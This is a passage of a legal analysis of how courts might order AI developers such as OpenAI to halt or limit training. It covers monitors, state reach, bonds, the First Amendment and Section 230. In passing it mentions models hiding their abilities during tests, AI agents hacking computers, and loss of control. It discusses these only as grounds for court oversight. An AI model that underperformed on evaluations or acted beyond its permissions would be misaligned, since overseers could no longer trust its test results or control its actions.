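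The judge would also have to keep the final decision. In 1997 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer manufacturers to take its web browser along with Windows, and appointed a law professor to work through the technical and legal issues. The appeals court set aside both the order and the appointment in *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), partly because the judge had handed too much of the case to the professor. A reviewer in an AI case could advise, but OpenAI would need a way to challenge a refusal by the reviewer in court.

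California judges may tolerate looser wording. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the Supreme Court of California upheld a preliminary nuisance injunction against gang members in a San Jose neighborhood. The order banned, among other things, "annoying" residents, which the court found clear enough in context. The court also held that a nuisance order can forbid acts that are not crimes. The nonprofits can use both points, but people don't have as clear a shared understanding of when a model has become "more capable" as they do of when a gang is annoying its neighbors.

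A precisely worded order doesn't guarantee that a company will obey it either. In 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case, used the Unfair Competition Law to order Apple to stop blocking app developers from pointing customers to other ways to pay. When the order took effect in 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27 percent commission on purchases made through them. She held Apple in contempt in April 2025, after more than a year of dispute. A company ordered not to train "more capable" models would have far more ways to follow the order's wording while evading its purpose.

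### Monitors and consent decrees

A judge can appoint a court monitor to check the defendant's compliance between hearings and report back. Monitors are often part of a consent decree, an order that the parties negotiate and the judge approves. A technology company that helped write the decree can't easily claim that its terms rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, and if the decree includes a monitor, the company has already agreed to the oversight.

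The main precedent is again Microsoft. Under the settlement that ended the government's antitrust case in 2002, a committee of three technical experts worked full-time on compliance, with access to Windows source code, at Microsoft's expense. The decree was due to expire in 2007 but lasted until 2011 because Microsoft took years to write usable instructions that would let rivals' software communicate with Windows. A committee inside an AI company would have to decide whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test, which is much harder than the experts' task of testing whether Microsoft's instructions worked.

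After finding in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, a judge imposed a monitor on the company. Apple unsuccessfully challenged the monitor over his fees and his requests to interview senior executives. He stayed two years, but he was examining Apple's antitrust training and policies, which, unlike an AI model, do not change from week to week.

However, a defendant that agrees to an order may still violate it. Facebook accepted a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Defendants also agree to a decree only if they fear something worse, which is why Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use only after years of litigation. Early in an AI case, a judge might start by appointing a monitor who cannot approve anything and only counts incidents, reads logs and reports serious incidents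 within a day. A monitor could tell the judge how many of the incidents under investigation are serious, which Florida and OpenAI dispute.

### Training in another state

Florida's consumer statute provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware noted, and OpenAI does little if any of its training there. The request could still succeed, because a court with power over a company can order it to act or stop acting elsewhere, and Florida has also sued under nuisance and negligence law, which don't contain that phrase. A Florida judge could fine OpenAI for disobeying an order, since its people and money are within reach of the state's courts as long as it sells ChatGPT to Floridians.

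The bigger obstacle to a Florida order against training in other states is constitutional. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states, and training a model is lawful in California and Texas. Florida would have a better case for an order that keeps a model out of Florida. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. A Florida judge could similarly bar the sale in Florida of any model trained without outside review. The comparison is weaker, though, because California's voters had approved the pork rule, while a judge would be making this one.

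The San Francisco court has an easier task, since most of the companies run their AI research from California. An order would bind the company itself, so the company could not escape it by moving its computers to another state. But the Unfair Competition Law has geographic limits. The Supreme Court of California refused in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) to apply it to overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states, and the developers will cite that case if executives elsewhere made the relevant decisions.

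An order that covers only some people can also affect many others if the company can't tell whom it covers. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI may not offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. By contrast, when Minnesota banned tools that undress people, xAI told a court that it would suspend features for users in that state (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). Companies can usually estimate where a user is, which makes a state-by-state ban on a feature practical, but a training run has no users to separate by location.

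### Rivals and the bond

An order against OpenAI could also bind a cloud company that knowingly trained a model for it in breach of the order. The order would not bind Microsoft or Amazon when they develop their own models, and an American judge would have little power over a Chinese developer with no business in the United States, just as the judge in Honolulu had little power over CERN. Rivals would probably continue, which would reduce the benefit of a halt. They might progress more slowly if they learn from the leaders' models, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in 2025, but they could also hire the leaders' idle researchers. Rivals' progress matters less for a narrow order, because stopping one company's agents from hacking helps their likely victims whatever other companies do.

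Private plaintiffs must normally post a bond, which is a serious problem for the nonprofits. If a year's delay would cost the developers $50 billion, as in the earlier example, a bond of even 1 percent would be $500 million. A judge can reduce or waive the bond for a plaintiff who cannot afford one, and federal judges have often set very small bonds in environmental cases. But if the order proves mistaken, the defendant can usually recover no more than the bond. Waiving it would leave the developers with the whole loss, so a judge would have another reason to refuse a broad order.

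Florida's rules let a judge waive the bond when the state is the plaintiff, which gives Florida an advantage. Judge Chesney required no bond from Amazon, though it could easily have paid one.

### The speech objection

The First Amendment limits what a judge may order, especially when the order is a prior restraint, which forbids speech before anyone has spoken. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), however, the Court let New York use a nuisance law to close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Plaintiffs suing AI developers will want orders like the one in *Arcara*, aimed at hacking or loss of control rather than at ideas.

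Florida's requests differ greatly in how easily a court could order and enforce them. Misleading advertising has no constitutional protection, so a court could bar OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe if Florida proves that the claim is false. Uthmeier also wants OpenAI to warn users of ChatGPT's risks at every log-in and to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language, Sutton reported. Courts accept compulsory warnings more readily when the facts are not in dispute, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is unsafe. The ban on first-person language would be the easiest of Florida's requests to enforce, since anyone could search an answer for the word "I", but it also most directly dictates what words a chatbot may produce.

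OpenAI first has to show that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, comparing its chatbots to video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Even if other judges agree with her, OpenAI could still invoke its users' rights against an order that keeps everyone under 18 off ChatGPT.

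A Florida law bars children under 14 from having social media accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A lower court blocked the law, but on 14 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, lifted that injunction, Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026) reported. The appeals court reasoned that the law defines platforms by their functions and features, not by what people say on them, so the state needs only an important interest and a reasonably tailored rule. The next day it lifted an injunction against a Georgia law because the industry group NetChoice had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

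Florida can describe its request about conversations that ChatGPT prolongs as a rule about a feature. But OpenAI would be defending itself against one order, so it would not have to meet the burden of challenging a whole statute, as in the Georgia case. The Florida ruling does not fully apply either. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about anti-abortion protesters in Florida, the Supreme Court held that an injunction must burden no more speech than necessary, a stricter test than it applies to a similar statute. The Court worried that judges could use injunctions to censor particular people. An order excluding all minors from ChatGPT would also go further than the social media law, which allows accounts at 16 without a parent's consent.

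xAI's fight with Minnesota shows how unsettled the law is. The state's ban on undressing tools, with fines of up to $500,000, passed with one vote against it. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, nearly 12 weeks after the law was enacted and five days before it took effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September because xAI had not shown irreparable harm (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). He did not decide the First Amendment question. In October a higher court suspended the law at xAI's request, as news.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot* reported. t3n's *Per einstweiliger Verfügung* (2026) gives free speech as the reason, though that may be xAI's argument and not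 the court's finding.

Minnesota argued that a company that waits until the last minute to sue cannot be facing an emergency. OpenAI could make the same argument against Florida, which sued in June and asked for a temporary injunction almost four months later. Florida would answer that the attack on Hugging Face happened between the two filings.

### Output, code and training runs

An order about what a chatbot may tell its users raises the speech objection most directly. An order against publishing code or weights raises it less directly, because code does things as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than ordinary code, because a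 programmer can learn how a program works by reading its code, but hardly anybody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin granted the government a preliminary injunction to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but he thought a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The case supports early orders against publishing the weights of dangerous AI models, but it also shows that such an order is useless once somebody else publishes the same thing. The government could also rely on a statute protecting atomic secrets, whereas no statute forbids publishing a model's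 weights because the model is dangerous.

A training run is further from speech than a chatbot's answers are, because a computer spends weeks adjusting numbers and nobody communicates anything. Developers can reply that the government can't suppress speech by attacking the means of producing it. *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) is a good precedent for them. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. But the order that Florida wants is meant to stop a loss of control, and would apply equally to a model that wrote poems and one that only designed chips. A court that followed *Arcara* would probably uphold it against a speech challenge. For plaintiffs, a halt to training is harder to word, supervise and justify than a limit on a chatbot's answers, but it is less vulnerable under the First Amendment.

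### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that others provide. It can defeat injunctions as well as claims for money. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the Supreme Court of California relied on it to free the review site Yelp from an order to remove a customer's posts.

The defense fits AI developers poorly because a chatbot composes its own answers. During a 2023 argument in a case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing among other people's content and so falls outside the law's protection. A developer could answer that the user's prompt supplies the harmful part, as xAI argued in Amsterdam about Grok's images. That argument might work where a chatbot only repeats what a user typed or quotes a website. The defense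 would not help against a claim that an agent broke into a computer, or against an order about training, because neither treats the developer as a publisher.
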